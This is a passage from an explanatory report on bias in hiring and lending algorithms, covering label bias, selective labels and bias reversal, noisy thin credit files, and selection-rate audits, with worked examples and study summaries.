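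Obermeyer and colleagues could show that cost was a poor stand-in for illness because the hospital had recorded both. They note that hiring algorithms also learn from biased labels, but most employers have no second record to check those labels against, which is the most important difference from the hospital case. The chain that Benson and colleagues studied came closest to having such a record, with sales figures for a small minority of its staff.

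### When wrong labels do most harm

How much harm wrong labels do depends on the model's other inputs. Suppose the invented firm gives its applicants a skills test that every qualified person passes and every unqualified person fails. As before, it trains a model on the managers' marks. It then advances the 200 people with the highest model scores, breaking ties at random. As in the last section, 80% of group A and 20% of group B have the address, regardless of qualification.

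| The model's inputs | Average score, qualified A | Average score, qualified B | Qualified A who advance | Qualified B who advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test only | 0.80 | 0.80 | About 100 of 200 | About 100 of 200 |
| Test and address | 0.87 | 0.73 | 160 of 200 | 40 of 200 |
| Test and group | 1.00 | 0.60 | 200 of 200 | 0 of 200 |

With only the test result, the model cannot separate applicants whose labels are wrong from the others who passed, so the harm falls equally on everyone who passed. Adding the address shifts most of the harm to group B. In all three cases, everyone who advances is qualified, so the recruiters who interview them would not notice a problem.

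A model's true positive rate is the share of people with a good outcome whom it selects. Here the gap between the groups' true positive rates is about 0 when the model uses only the test, 0.6 with the address added, and 1 with group membership itself.

Ceccon and colleagues ran a comparable experiment on real data. For each of the eight combinations of dataset and trait whose proxy strength they had measured, they changed a chosen share of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative before training. They left the protected trait out of the inputs and tested each model on data with unaltered labels. The table gives the gap in true positive rates, averaged over ten runs, for logistic regression on the tabular datasets and neural networks on the two medical image datasets. The second column gives the AUC for predicting the trait from the other features.

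| Dataset and trait | Proxy strength | No labels flipped | 20% flipped | 80% flipped | All flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, sex | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Adult, marital status | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Crime rates, race | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Adult, sex | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Skin images, skin type | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
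| German credit, age | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Compas, race | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Folktables, race | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

In the Adult income data, flipping a fifth of the positive labels raised the gap between men and women from 0.08 to 0.21. By comparison, the invented firm's managers got two-fifths wrong. In Folktables and Compas, where proxies were weak, even flipping every positive label made no statistically significant difference to the gap.

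Wrong labels still did harm in Folktables, where the true positive rate of the advantaged group fell too. Qualified As lose out in the same way in the invented firm when the model has only the test. The gap between the groups stays small because the model makes more mistakes about both. An employer with weak proxies and biased managers could therefore have a tool that treats the groups similarly but turns away good applicants from both.

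Ceccon and colleagues also removed features one at a time, starting with the one most correlated with the trait, and found that wrong labels then widened the gap less. Removing only the most correlated feature made a large difference for marital status in Adult but almost none in Folktables.

### Leaving a group out of the training data

Ceccon and colleagues tested a common explanation for unfair models, that the training data include too few people from the disadvantaged group. They removed members of the group from the training data but kept them in the test data. Removing 80% of them made no significant difference to the gap in any of the eight cases. Removing all of them raised the gap from 0.08 to 0.21 for sex in Adult and from 0.01 to 0.06 in the chest X-rays, lowered it for marital status in Adult, and changed it little in the other cases.

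If a feature means the same thing in both groups, a model can learn its meaning from one of them. In the invented firm, all the labels for group A are correct, so a model trained only on those 500 people would learn that passing the skills test means "suitable" and would score qualified Bs correctly. Adding group B to the training data would introduce the 80 wrong labels. A model can't rely on one group's data this way if the same feature means different things in different groups, for example if a career break usually has one cause among men and another among women.

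Ceccon and colleagues suggest that even with 20% of the labels flipped, it may be better to leave the disadvantaged group out of training entirely. The gap was smaller without the group in six of the eight cases, but the difference exceeded the variation between runs in only one of them, marital status in the Adult dataset. They also warn against using their results as an excuse to neglect inclusion. They advise saving scarce, carefully labelled data on disadvantaged groups for testing models, where it does more good than in training.

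### What the experiment took as the truth

The test data that Ceccon and colleagues call "unbiased" is a random sample of the original dataset without the errors they added, but the original may have errors of its own. Compas, for example, records whether people reoffended, and the police can only record the offences they find out about. The experiment therefore measures the harm from additional label bias, and the gaps in the "no labels flipped" column may already be partly due to the original records.

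The added errors were also simpler than real ones. Ceccon and colleagues changed a fixed share of one group's good outcomes to bad ones and added no undeserved good outcomes. Real managers may be harsher on some people within a group, such as mothers or people with a strong accent, and may also be too kind to people they like. The figures in the table illustrate the mechanism but are not a forecast for any particular employer.

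An employer with no clean data can still check whether one group's outcomes are harder to predict than another's, which is a warning sign of bias. If managers wrongly reject some qualified members of a group more or less at random, people with very similar features end up with opposite labels, and that group's outcomes become harder to predict. Ceccon and colleagues used this effect to build a measure that compares how well a model separates good from bad outcomes in each group. The measure rose as they flipped more labels in nearly all of the datasets, though barely in Compas. They set no threshold for concern, and they acknowledge that it may be impossible to tell biased data from data in which the groups really do differ. The measure would also be worse at detecting a manager who discriminates consistently, because a model can easily learn a consistent pattern. Ceccon and colleagues advise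 developers to compare several possible labels before choosing one.

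## What is never recorded about people who were turned away

Unlike the invented firm, an organisation that judges people by how they later perform or repay has labels only for those it selected, so nobody knows how the people it turned away would have done. Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes meeting this problem as a graduate student, when he advised a company that wanted to use machine learning for very small loans. If the model would have refused a loan that an officer had approved, the company could check whether the borrower repaid. But it had no repayment records for applicants its officers had refused, including those the model would have approved, so it could not identify the good borrowers its officers had wrongly turned away.

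### How one set of decisions can favour either group

Suppose the invented firm stops marking everyone and instead records how well its new employees perform. Ability is now spread evenly from 0 to 100 in both groups, and performance equals ability. Managers learn each applicant's ability in an interview but don't record it. They hire every A above 50 and every B above 70, which makes 250 As and 150 Bs. The developer then fits a model with group as its only input.

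| What the model predicts | Whose records it learns from | Group A | Group B | Group it favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether managers hired the person | All applicants | 50% | 30% | A |
| Performance | People hired | 75 | 85 | B |
| Performance, entered as zero for everyone rejected | All applicants | 37.5 | 25.5 | A |

The true average is 50 in both groups. A model trained on who was hired reproduces the managers' double standard. One trained on the performance of those hired favours group B, because its records include only the Bs who met the higher standard. Entering zero for everyone rejected restores the double standard, because it treats each rejection as proof of failure. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) describes both predicting the recruiter's decision and entering zeros as common approaches.

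Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, call the result in the middle row bias reversal. They prove that, under certain conditions, the more biased managers are against a group, the more a model trained on the people hired favours that group. If the invented managers raised the cutoff for Bs to 90, they would hire only 10% of them, but those hired would average 95.

Reversal does not make the model accurate or fair. It overrates both groups, and it overrates Bs more. It also depends on several conditions:

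- The model has to learn from outcomes, and only from people who have one. The other two designs in the table inherit the bias.
- Managers must know something relevant that the file leaves out. If the file contained each applicant's ability, the model would learn that an A and a B who both scored 80 perform equally well, and it would score them the same.
- The outcomes must be accurate. If managers also rated the Bs they hired 10 points too low, the average of 85 would fall to 75 and the advantage would disappear.
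- The discrimination has to work like a higher bar. If managers instead hired 30% of Bs by lottery, those Bs would average 50, and the model would favour As.

Deleting the group column weakens the reversal. Suppose the model sees only the address from the earlier sections, where 80% of As and 20% of Bs live north of the river. It then predicts 76.3 for people north of the river and 82.1 for people south of it, so the average prediction is about 3.5 points higher for Bs than for As, instead of 10. Here the proxy helps the group that managers discriminated against. But Rambachan and Roth show that a proxy can also hurt that group when features reveal group membership imperfectly. If the Bs excluded by a higher bar mostly live north of the river, their absence raises the average recorded there, which mostly benefits As.

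Rambachan and Roth tested their theory on New York City's records of police stops from 2008 to 2013. Officers learn whether someone is carrying contraband only by searching them, so bias against a group leads to more searches and adds records about the group instead of removing them. Rambachan and Roth deleted some of the real searches to simulate different degrees of bias against African Americans. As the simulated bias grew, a model trained on what searches found put fewer African Americans in the riskiest half. Models trained on the decision to search, or on records that counted everyone not searched as carrying nothing, put more African Americans in that half. The simulation confirms that the mechanism works on realistic data, but it can't show how often real employers or lenders meet the theory's conditions.

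A similar distortion can occur in credit. Suppose half the applicants in each of two groups would repay. A lender approves 80% of those who would repay and 40% of those who wouldn't in the first group, but only 40% and 10% in the second. Its records then show repayment rates of 67% and 80%, so the group it treated more harshly looks safer. Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024), in *How to be fair?*, prove that this kind of selection multiplies each group's odds of a good outcome by a constant, whereas wrong labels distort the record differently. They also show that minimising a fairness measure on biased data does not always produce the fairest result. A developer therefore needs to know whether the record contains wrong labels, missing people or both before choosing a correction.

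### Correcting a model using only the people who got through

Missing outcomes can also mislead someone trying to make a model fairer. Suppose the invented firm keeps scores from an imperfect skills test. In both groups, the scores of people who could do the job are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Managers used only the test, and again hired As who scored above 50 and Bs who scored above 70.

A new cutoff of 80 for everyone would pass 20% of the qualified people in each group. But an auditor who has outcomes only for past hires would find that 40% of the qualified As and 67% of the qualified Bs score above 80, so the cutoff would look unfair to As. To pass half the qualified hires in each group, the auditor would set the cutoff at 75 for As and 85 for Bs. Among all applicants, that would pass 25% of qualified As and only 15% of qualified Bs, so the correction would put Bs at a disadvantage when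 managers had already treated them more harshly.

In *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, Kallus and Zhou (2018) give general conditions under which this happens. They study the correction proposed by Hardt and colleagues, which sets a separate cutoff for each group to equalize their true positive rates. In a simulation with 100,000 loan applicants, correcting the model on approved borrowers alone always left the disadvantaged group's cutoff too high.

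They also used New York's stop records to train a model to predict who was carrying a weapon. They adjusted it so that, among people the police had stopped, it targeted 11% of innocent people in every racial group. When they reweighted the records to match the city's population, the estimate stayed at 11% for non-Hispanic White people but rose to 14% for Black people, 15% for Black Hispanic people and 20% for White Hispanic people. These estimates assume that the police data differ from the city mainly in precinct and race.

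Kallus and Zhou's result is compatible with Rambachan and Roth's, because both follow from the fact that people who cleared a higher bar are a stronger selection of their group. A model that generalises from them overrates the rest of the group, and an auditor who bases cutoffs on them sets the cutoffs too high for the rest. The reversal that Rambachan and Roth describe requires managers to have information missing from the file, whereas Kallus and Zhou's problem can arise even if every past decision used only recorded details.

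### How a model limits its own next training set

Once a model chooses people, its decisions determine which outcomes the developer sees next. Suppose the invented firm's model predicts an average performance of 70 for applicants north of the river and 40 for those south of it, and the firm hires from any area that scores above 50. The true averages are 55 and 60. The firm hires only northerners, sees them average 55, and retrains the model, which corrects the northern estimate. The southern estimate stays at 40 because the firm has no southern hires to measure. The firm goes on rejecting southerners indefinitely, although they would perform better on average, and its records contain no sign of the mistake.

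If the model is trained to predict who was hired instead of who performed well, each round also adds new rejected southerners to the training data, which makes the model's error look like a well-supported pattern. In lending, a refusal can keep the applicant from building a repayment record, which is one way people end up with thin credit files.

Monitoring only the people who are accepted will not reliably reveal the problem. In *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove that equal results among accepted people do not guarantee equal results among all applicants. The true positive rate among accepted people is 100% in both groups because everyone in that sample was accepted, however many good applicants the lender refused. A lender that adjusts its model to equalise repayment between groups of borrowers can also do so just by choosing similar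 borrowers, without treating the groups' applicants equally.

### Comparing lenient and strict decision-makers

Some loan officers and recruiters accept more applicants than others, and these differences give researchers some of the missing information. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses them in a method called contraction.

Suppose a lender assigns applicants to officers at random. A lenient officer approves 90 of 100 applicants, and a strict one approves 70 of another 100. A researcher takes the lenient officer's 90 borrowers and removes the 20 whom the model rates riskiest. The model would have approved the remaining 70, and all of them have repayment records. If 5 of them defaulted, compared with 7 of the strict officer's 70, the model did better at the same approval rate. This method, called contraction, can't test a model that would approve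 more people than the lenient officer did, because the 10 people that officer refused have no repayment records.

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, try to estimate outcomes for everyone, including people whose outcomes were never recorded. They reason that if a judge released nearly all of a random set of defendants, the misconduct rate among those released would be close to the true rate for all defendants. New York had no such judge, so they extrapolated from its more lenient ones. They found that a conventional model gave Black defendants risk scores 2.5 percentage points higher than White defendants with the same underlying risk of misconduct. Their corrected model removed the gap and reduced the average squared error by 12.1%. They suggest using the method in lending, but it would require loan officers who approve almost everyone,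 or a long extrapolation from those who approve fewer. It also adjusts the inputs by race, which could count as disparate treatment.

D'Amour explains newer methods, published by Ben-Michael and colleagues in 2025, for comparing officers who have an AI tool with officers who don't. If the lender assigns applicants to the two groups of officers at random, each group should get the same share of applicants who would default if given a loan. Suppose 8 of every 100 applicants get a loan and default without the tool, and 5 do with it. Officers with the tool must then have refused 3 more applicants per 100 who would have defaulted, even though nobody knows how many would have defaulted in total.

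An auditor can be less certain about a model that would make decisions alone. If it would approve 10 people whom the officers refused, anywhere from none to all 10 might default. Ben-Michael and colleagues narrow the range by combining outcomes from both sets of officers, but some uncertainty remains. If 8 of those 10 people belong to group B, most of it concerns that group, and an auditor would have to guess to report a single error rate for the group.

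### Guessing how refused borrowers would have repaid

Credit modellers often fill in the missing outcomes, a practice called reject inference. In the simplest version, they assume that refused applicants would have repaid at the same rate as approved borrowers with similar files. If a lender approves 60 of 100 applicants with identical files and 54 of those 60 repay (90%), the modeller assumes that 36 of the 40 refused applicants would have repaid too. A related method gives more weight to approved borrowers who resemble the people refused. If one kind of applicant had a one-in-five chance of approval, each one approved counts five times.

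Both methods assume that approved and refused applicants with the same recorded details would have repaid at the same rate. If officers refused the 40 because of something they noticed in conversation, perhaps only 20 would have repaid, and the true rate for all 100 would be 74%, not 90%. The lender's files would be the same in either case, so the lender cannot use them to test the assumption. Kallus and Zhou note that the assumption can also fail if applicants take another lender's offer for reasons related to their creditworthiness. And if the lender has never approved a certain kind of applicant, it has no similar borrowers to estimate from.

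Valdrighi and colleagues show how errors in the filled-in outcomes distort a measured gap between groups. Let r be the share of a group that the lender rejects, and ε the average amount by which the predictions overstate how many of those people would repay. For the share of each group that would repay,

$$\text{measured gap} = \text{true gap} + (r_A\varepsilon_A - r_B\varepsilon_B)$$

Suppose groups A and B are equally creditworthy, and the lender rejects 50% of group A and 70% of group B. If the predictions are right for rejected members of group A but 10 points too low for rejected members of group B, group A will appear 7 points more creditworthy overall. The higher a group's rejection rate, the more an error about its rejected members distorts the estimate for the whole group.

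Even auditors with unusually full access lack repayment outcomes for people who were turned away. For *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) obtained all the risk variables used by a large US online lending platform, and repayments on 79,251 loans it had funded. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7% a year, compared with 8.3–8.8% for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to men returned 8.3%, and loans to women 9.1%. Coots and colleagues trace these differences partly to risk estimates that were too low for Black borrowers and too high for women. The results are good evidence about the prices borrowers paid, but they cannot show whether the platform refused Black applicants or women who would have repaid. Bias reversal would predict that the platform underestimated Black borrowers' risk if past lenders had held them to a higher standard, but the audit did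 not test that explanation.

Auditors can compare selection rates without knowing anyone's outcome. For measures that require outcomes, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) examines how much researchers can still learn about the best available trade-offs between accuracy and fairness when some outcomes are missing.

### Interviewing people to learn about them

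The most direct remedy is to select some people partly to learn how they perform, which computer scientists call exploration. Li and colleagues tested this with 88,666 applications made between 2016 and 2019 for consulting, financial analysis and data science jobs at a Fortune 500 company. Recruiters rejected about 95% of applicants based on their résumés alone, and about a tenth of interviews led to a hire.

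Li and colleagues trained a standard model to predict whether an applicant would be hired if interviewed, using people the firm had interviewed in 2016 and 2017. A second, exploring model began with the same predictions but added a bonus for uncertainty:

$$\text{score} = \text{predicted chance of being hired} + 1.96 \times \text{uncertainty}$$

Predictions are more uncertain for applicants whose details are rare in the training data. When two applicants have the same predicted chance, the exploring model therefore selects the one whose prediction is more uncertain. Li and colleagues had both models select from people who applied between January 2018 and April 2019, and updated the models after every 100 applications.

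| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic | Women | Hired if interviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm's recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
| Standard model | 4.2% | 41% | 32% |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 38% | 27% |

The standard model more than halved the Black and Hispanic share of interviewees, even though it learned only from people who had an outcome, which is a condition for bias reversal. This is possibly because recruiters at this firm knew little about applicants beyond what was in the file. They never met applicants, and the software showed them mostly standardised information. The label was also the firm's own hiring decision, which may have been biased. Rambachan and Roth's theory concerns what happens as bias increases, so the result does not refute it, but it shows that employers can't count on reversal to protect a group.

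The exploring model chose far more Black and Hispanic applicants without being instructed to. Its inputs included applicants' race and sex, which raises a disparate treatment concern. When Li and colleagues removed those inputs, the Black and Hispanic share fell to 14%, still above the recruiters' figure.

The hire rates of 32% and 27% are estimates, because the firm never interviewed many of the people the models chose. Li and colleagues estimated them by weighting similar applicants whom the firm had interviewed, which relies on the same assumption as reject inference. They could partly check that assumption because the firm assigned applicants to recruiters at random. If recruiters had been spotting hidden talent, applicants selected by strict recruiters should have done better in interviews than those selected by lenient ones, but they did not.

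Evidence from people the firm did interview supports the same conclusion. Some of them ranked in the top half under only one of two models, the exploring model or a model of the recruiters' preferences. The firm had hired 16.6% of those who ranked there under the exploring model and 6.3% of those who did under the recruiter model. The evidence is weaker for borderline applicants, who got an interview only because they were assigned a lenient recruiter. The firm hired an estimated 8.5% of those with high scores from the exploring model and 6.3% of those with low scores, a difference that could be due to chance.

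Because this was not a live trial, the models could learn only from applicants whom the recruiters had also chosen, and neither showed much sign of learning over the 16 months. In a separate simulation, Li and colleagues made Black applicants steadily stronger during 2018, until all of them would have been hired if interviewed. The exploring model adapted quickly, but the standard model took much longer because it selected so few Black applicants that it had few successful ones to learn from.

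Exploration is riskier in lending than in hiring. A wasted interview takes some staff time, but a loan made partly to gain information can end in a default that costs the lender money and damages the borrower's credit record. Valdrighi and colleagues designed an algorithm that encourages exploration while limiting the gap between groups. It performed about as well as one given every true outcome, but only in partly simulated settings, where no one lost money. A real lender could limit its losses by approving a small random sample of applicants just below its cutoff, though it would learn nothing about those far below.

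## Thin and unreliable records in credit and hiring

A model can reject good applicants from one group even if every label is correct and no outcomes are missing. This happens when its features contain less information about that group than about others. In lending, the usual cause is a thin file, a credit record with too little history to support a reliable score. In hiring, a test or résumé may indicate ability less reliably for some applicants than for others.

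### Why noise hurts strong applicants

In 1972 the economist Edmund Phelps described how an employer without any prejudice could still treat two groups differently. The employer can't observe an applicant's skill directly. It has only a signal, such as a test score, which equals the skill plus a random error. A very high score probably owes something to luck, so the best prediction lies between the score and the average for the applicant's group:

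$$\text{prediction} = \text{mean} + \text{reliability} \times (\text{signal} - \text{mean})$$

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in skill. An employer can take scores at face value if reliability is 1, but must predict the mean for everyone if it is 0. Economists call the resulting unequal treatment "statistical discrimination."

Suppose the invented firm tests its applicants and hires those whose predicted ability is above 70. Average ability is 50 in both groups, and one applicant from each group scores 80. The test has a reliability of 0.9 for group A, so the group A applicant's predicted ability is 50 + 0.9 × 30 = 77, and the firm hires them. The reliability is only 0.5 for group B, so the group B applicant's predicted ability is 50 + 0.5 × 30 = 65, and the firm rejects them. An applicant from group A needs to score just over 72 to get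 the job, while one from group B needs more than 90.

Both predictions are right on average. People in group B who score 80 have an average ability of 65, because many of them scored above their ability by luck. Those who deserved their scores lose out. If ability follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 in both groups, someone with a true ability of 80 has a 94% chance of being hired if they are in group A, but a 25% chance if they are in group B.

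Noise can also help a group, depending on the cutoff:

| Cutoff for predicted ability | Share of group A who pass | Share of group B who pass |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 8% | 3% |
| 40 | 76% | 83% |

An unreliable test pulls predictions towards the mean, so strong applicants fall below a cutoff set above the mean, and weak applicants rise above a cutoff set below it.

These figures assume that the firm knows which scores are unreliable. Using group membership to adjust for unreliability would be disparate treatment, but a credit model can get similar information from the number of accounts in a file. If the invented firm instead fitted one straight-line formula to everyone, 2.5% of As and 7.1% of Bs would pass the cutoff of 70, because the Bs' noisier scores include more extreme values. The Bs it hired would have an average ability of 70 and the As 83, and a manager could easily mistake that gap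 for a difference between the groups as a whole.

### How many people have no usable credit score

The latest official US count comes from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator. *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate* (Kambara and Luce, 2025) estimates that 7.0 million adults, or 2.7%, had no credit record in December 2020. Another 9.8%, about 25 million, had a record that was too out of date or too sparse for a commercial scoring model to score. Together, these groups were about one adult in eight. The Federal Reserve's *Consumer & Community Context* gave the same totals in October 2025.

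Kambara and Luce also corrected the CFPB's widely quoted estimate that 25.9 million adults had no credit record in 2010. The corrected number is 13.5 million. The original data had left out people whose files contained only deferred student loans, debts in collection or closed accounts. Most of these people had files that the model could not score, so the share of adults without a usable score fell only slightly, from 19.3% to 18.4%. The correction does not include a breakdown by race or income.

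Some people with thin files have scores. *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem* (Zhao and Cochran, 2025) cites an estimate by the credit bureau Equifax that 62 million people had two or fewer accounts on file in 2022, whether or not a model could score them.

### How much noise costs mortgage applicants

In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) combined the credit records of 50 million Americans with data on their homes, mortgage lenders, incomes and likely ethnicity. They then tested how well a widely used credit score, VantageScore 3.0, predicted serious missed payments by mortgage applicants over the next two years. Rejected applicants had no mortgage to default on, so Blattner and Nelson looked at payments on other debts, such as credit cards and car loans.

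The score's AUC (the chance that it ranks someone who repays above someone who defaults) was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest.

One possible explanation for the gap is that the scoring formula fits the majority well and everyone else badly. To test this, Blattner and Nelson used data on about 365,000 applicants to train a separate model for each group, and then a single model that gave the groups equal weight. Neither approach changed the gap much, even with advanced machine learning. This is consistent with Ceccon and colleagues' finding that removing a group from the training data often changes little.

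The files themselves explained much more. The score had an AUC of 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14. Minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two accounts. The score was also less informative about people who had defaulted before. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business's account of the research, a single missed payment many years ago can do outsized damage to a thin file because the file contains little else to offset it.

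Differences in credit history length, account types and past defaults accounted for about half of the AUC gap. Most of the rest was among people who had never defaulted. Blattner and Nelson suspected that some of them had missed payments to payday lenders, which don't report to the main credit bureaus, but adding payday-loan records did not narrow the gap. Less stable incomes could make a first default harder to predict.

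To find out how the noise affects lending decisions, Blattner and Nelson modeled a lender that combines the credit score with everything else it knows about an applicant. They needed to know how well borrowers who had only just qualified repaid their loans, so they used the fact that US banks lend more freely in poorer areas shortly before regulators examine their lending there.

In the model, lenders approved about 35% of minority applicants and more than 50% of others. The random error in minority applicants' scores had a standard deviation 2.2 times as large as the error in other applicants' scores. Blattner and Nelson reduced this error to the level for other applicants, leaving everyone's risk of default unchanged. The minority approval rate rose by 8 percentage points, closing about half of the gap. Nearly half of the increase came from creditworthy people whom the lender had mistakenly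 refused.

For low-income applicants, the same change raised approvals by only 0.8 points, partly because better information also revealed more borrowers whom the lender should have refused. The paper's main finding that noise accounts for about half of the disparity in approvals therefore applies to minority applicants but not to low-income ones. The finding also comes from a simulation that relies on refinancing data and assumes that lenders compete perfectly.

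### More people or more information

An auditor who finds that a model makes more mistakes about one group needs to know the reason before recommending a remedy. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split each group's expected error into three parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{noise} + \text{bias} + \text{variance}$$

- Noise is the error that even the best possible model would make, because people with identical features can have different outcomes.
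- Bias, which in this formula has nothing to do with prejudice, is the error from using a type of model that can't fit the real pattern, such as a straight line for a curved relationship.
- Variance is the error that comes from learning from a limited sample, since a different sample would have produced a somewhat different model.

The gap between two groups' error rates is the sum of the gaps in bias, variance and noise. More rows of data reduce variance, and a more suitable type of model reduces bias, but only new features can reduce noise.

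Suppose a lender's model misclassifies 12% of borrowers in group A, for which it has 10,000 past borrowers, and 28% in group B, for which it has 400. Variance contributes 2 percentage points of group A's error and 10 of group B's. If variance is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of past borrowers, increasing group B's records to 10,000 would cut its error to 20%. The remaining 8-point gap comes from noise or bias, which adding more borrowers would not remove.

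Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in the Adult income records, where they trained models to predict who earned more than $50,000. The models missed different shares of the high earners among men and women. Increasing the training data from 1,000 people to 10,000 cut this gap by 40%, but they estimated that a gap of about 4 percentage points would remain even with unlimited data.

Chen and colleagues looked for the groups where the gap between women and men was widest, to work out which information was missing. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41% of high-earning women and 16% of high-earning men. In other occupations, it missed 54% of high-earning women and 46% of high-earning men. They suggest that dividing managerial jobs into finer categories could help.

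The invented firm could also collect more information about each applicant. If each applicant took three tests of the same quality, with unrelated errors, the reliability of the average for group B would be 0.75, up from 0.5 for a single test. An applicant from group B who averaged 80 would then have a prediction of 72.5 and get the job. Giving the single test to a million more applicants would leave its reliability for group B at 0.5.

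If the groups differ in noise and no new information is available, a model can equalise their error rates only by making worse predictions than its features allow. Chen and colleagues prove this but take the labels as given, so adding rows or features to the data would not correct label bias.

### Filling thin files with other data

Lenders can add information, known as alternative data, to what is in a traditional credit report. A main type is cash-flow data, which covers the deposits, spending and balances in a person's bank accounts. Zhao and Cochran tested cash-flow data for FinRegLab, a non-profit research organisation, with funding from JP Morgan Chase and Capital One. They used records of more than 400,000 people who had opened credit accounts in 2018 and 2019.

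The table shows simulated approval rates for a cautious lender that accepts a default risk of up to 3%. The first model uses only a traditional credit score, and the second is a logistic regression that adds cash-flow data.

| Applicants | Credit score only | With cash-flow data |
|---|---|---|
| All | 65.2% | 66.3% |
| White | 68.9% | 70.0% |
| Black or Hispanic | 56.8% | 57.5% |
| Middle or upper income | 69.7% | 71.5% |
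| Low to moderate income | 41.4% | 38.2% |

The racial gap in approvals stayed at about 12 points, while the income gap widened by 5 points. This may be because credit scores leave out income, but bank records show it. The new model approved 5.2% of the low-income people who went on to default, down from 6.2%. But only about 5% of the low-income people in the sample defaulted, so nearly all of the 3-point fall in approvals came from people who did not default in the first year.

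Changing the type of model had a larger effect than adding cash-flow data. With credit-bureau records alone, switching from logistic regression to machine learning raised approvals by 3.5 points for Black and Hispanic applicants and 2.5 points for White applicants. But Fuster and colleagues found that Black and Hispanic mortgage borrowers were less likely than others to gain from machine learning, so the effect seems to vary with the data and the type of loan.

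The test provides little evidence about the people who need alternative data most. Only about 2,000 people in the data had no credit score and 3,000 had a score based on one or two accounts, too few for Zhao and Cochran to report reliable results. They estimate that bank records could make 18 to 40 million more adults scorable, but this estimate uses the CFPB's figures for 2010. The top of the range exceeds the roughly 32 million adults who had no score in 2020. If 80% of those adults have usable bank records, which is Zhao and Cochran's most optimistic assumption, about 26 million could become scorable.

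The evidence for young businesses is more encouraging. Using data on more than 38,000 small-business loans, FinRegLab (2025) found that cash-flow data helped lenders judge risk more accurately, particularly for early-stage companies.

New data can also bring in new proxies. Blattner and Nelson cite earlier research which found that the variables in typical credit scores do not act as proxies for race or ethnicity, but a lender can't assume the same of every variable it might add. The models in *Credit Risk Estimation with Non-Financial Features* (2025) score people without a credit history from the devices they use, their online shopping and basic social and demographic details. Shopping habits could easily reveal someone's sex or age, and a bank statement may show donations to a place of worship. The experiment used synthetic data, so it can't show how much such features would help or harm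 real borrowers.

Even a large set of features may not give accurate predictions for every group. Coots and colleagues audited an online lender that used both traditional and alternative data. The lender withheld its own risk score, so they trained a model on the same features and found errors in its estimated risk for women and Black borrowers. Adding race and gender to the model corrected both errors, but US fair-lending law forbids lenders from using them.

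That result is compatible with Blattner and Nelson's finding that separate models for each group made little difference, because the two studies measured different things. Knowing a borrower's group can correct the estimate of that group's average risk without making it easier to tell which of its members will repay.

### Gaps in work records

There is less direct evidence about noisy records in hiring. Some employers check applicants' credit reports, and Blattner and Nelson cite an earlier estimate by Bartik and Nelson that these reports were about equally noisy for different groups when employers used them. Employers mostly look for negative information, such as past defaults, while the gap in mortgage lending was concentrated among people with clean files. A record can therefore be less reliable for one group in lending without being so in hiring.

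Résumé-parsing software, which converts a résumé into fields such as job title and years of experience, could also create thin records. Suppose the invented firm's parser does not recognise an applicant's foreign employer. If it leaves those years blank, the model has less information and its prediction should move towards the mean. If it enters zero, the error lowers the signal itself instead of adding random noise. An applicant whose signal was recorded as 60 instead of 80 would get a prediction of 59 even at a reliability of 0.9, and the firm would reject them. The same could happen to someone with informal work or a career break. An employer can look for such errors by comparing the parsed fields with the original résumés for a sample of applicants from each group.

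## Comparing selection rates between groups

The simplest fairness audit compares how many people a tool lets through from each group. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the employer selects or passes on to the next stage. The impact ratio compares that rate with the highest rate of any group:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{the group's selection rate}}{\text{the highest selection rate of any group}}$$

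Suppose the invented firm replaces its managers with a model that copies their marks exactly. From 1,000 applicants like the original ones, it selects 200 of the 500 in group A (40%) and 120 of the 500 in group B (24%). Group B's impact ratio is 24/40, or 0.6. Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is evidence of adverse impact, so the model fails.

The impact ratio measures decisions, so it depends on the firm's cutoff as well as its model. In the earlier example where the model used only an address, the groups' average scores were close, but the cutoff of 0.30 gave group B a ratio of 0.25.

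### A test that needs no labels

To calculate an impact ratio, an auditor needs to know only each applicant's group and whether the tool selected them. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* that this comparison does not require the true labels. Label bias therefore cannot hide the gap. An auditor who instead checked the invented firm's model against the managers' marks would find no mistakes in either group, because the model copies those marks.

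An auditor cannot tell from the ratio why the gap exists. At a second hypothetical firm, 200 of 500 As and 120 of 500 Bs are qualified, and the model selects exactly those people. Its ratio is also 0.6, but it rejects no qualified applicants, while the first firm rejects 80 qualified Bs. A public comment on hiring-audit rules, published by New York City, objected that relying on impact ratios alone means treating any difference in scores as bias, regardless of whether the scores are valid. In a disparate-impact case, the employer can argue that the scores are valid after the applicants have shown the gap.

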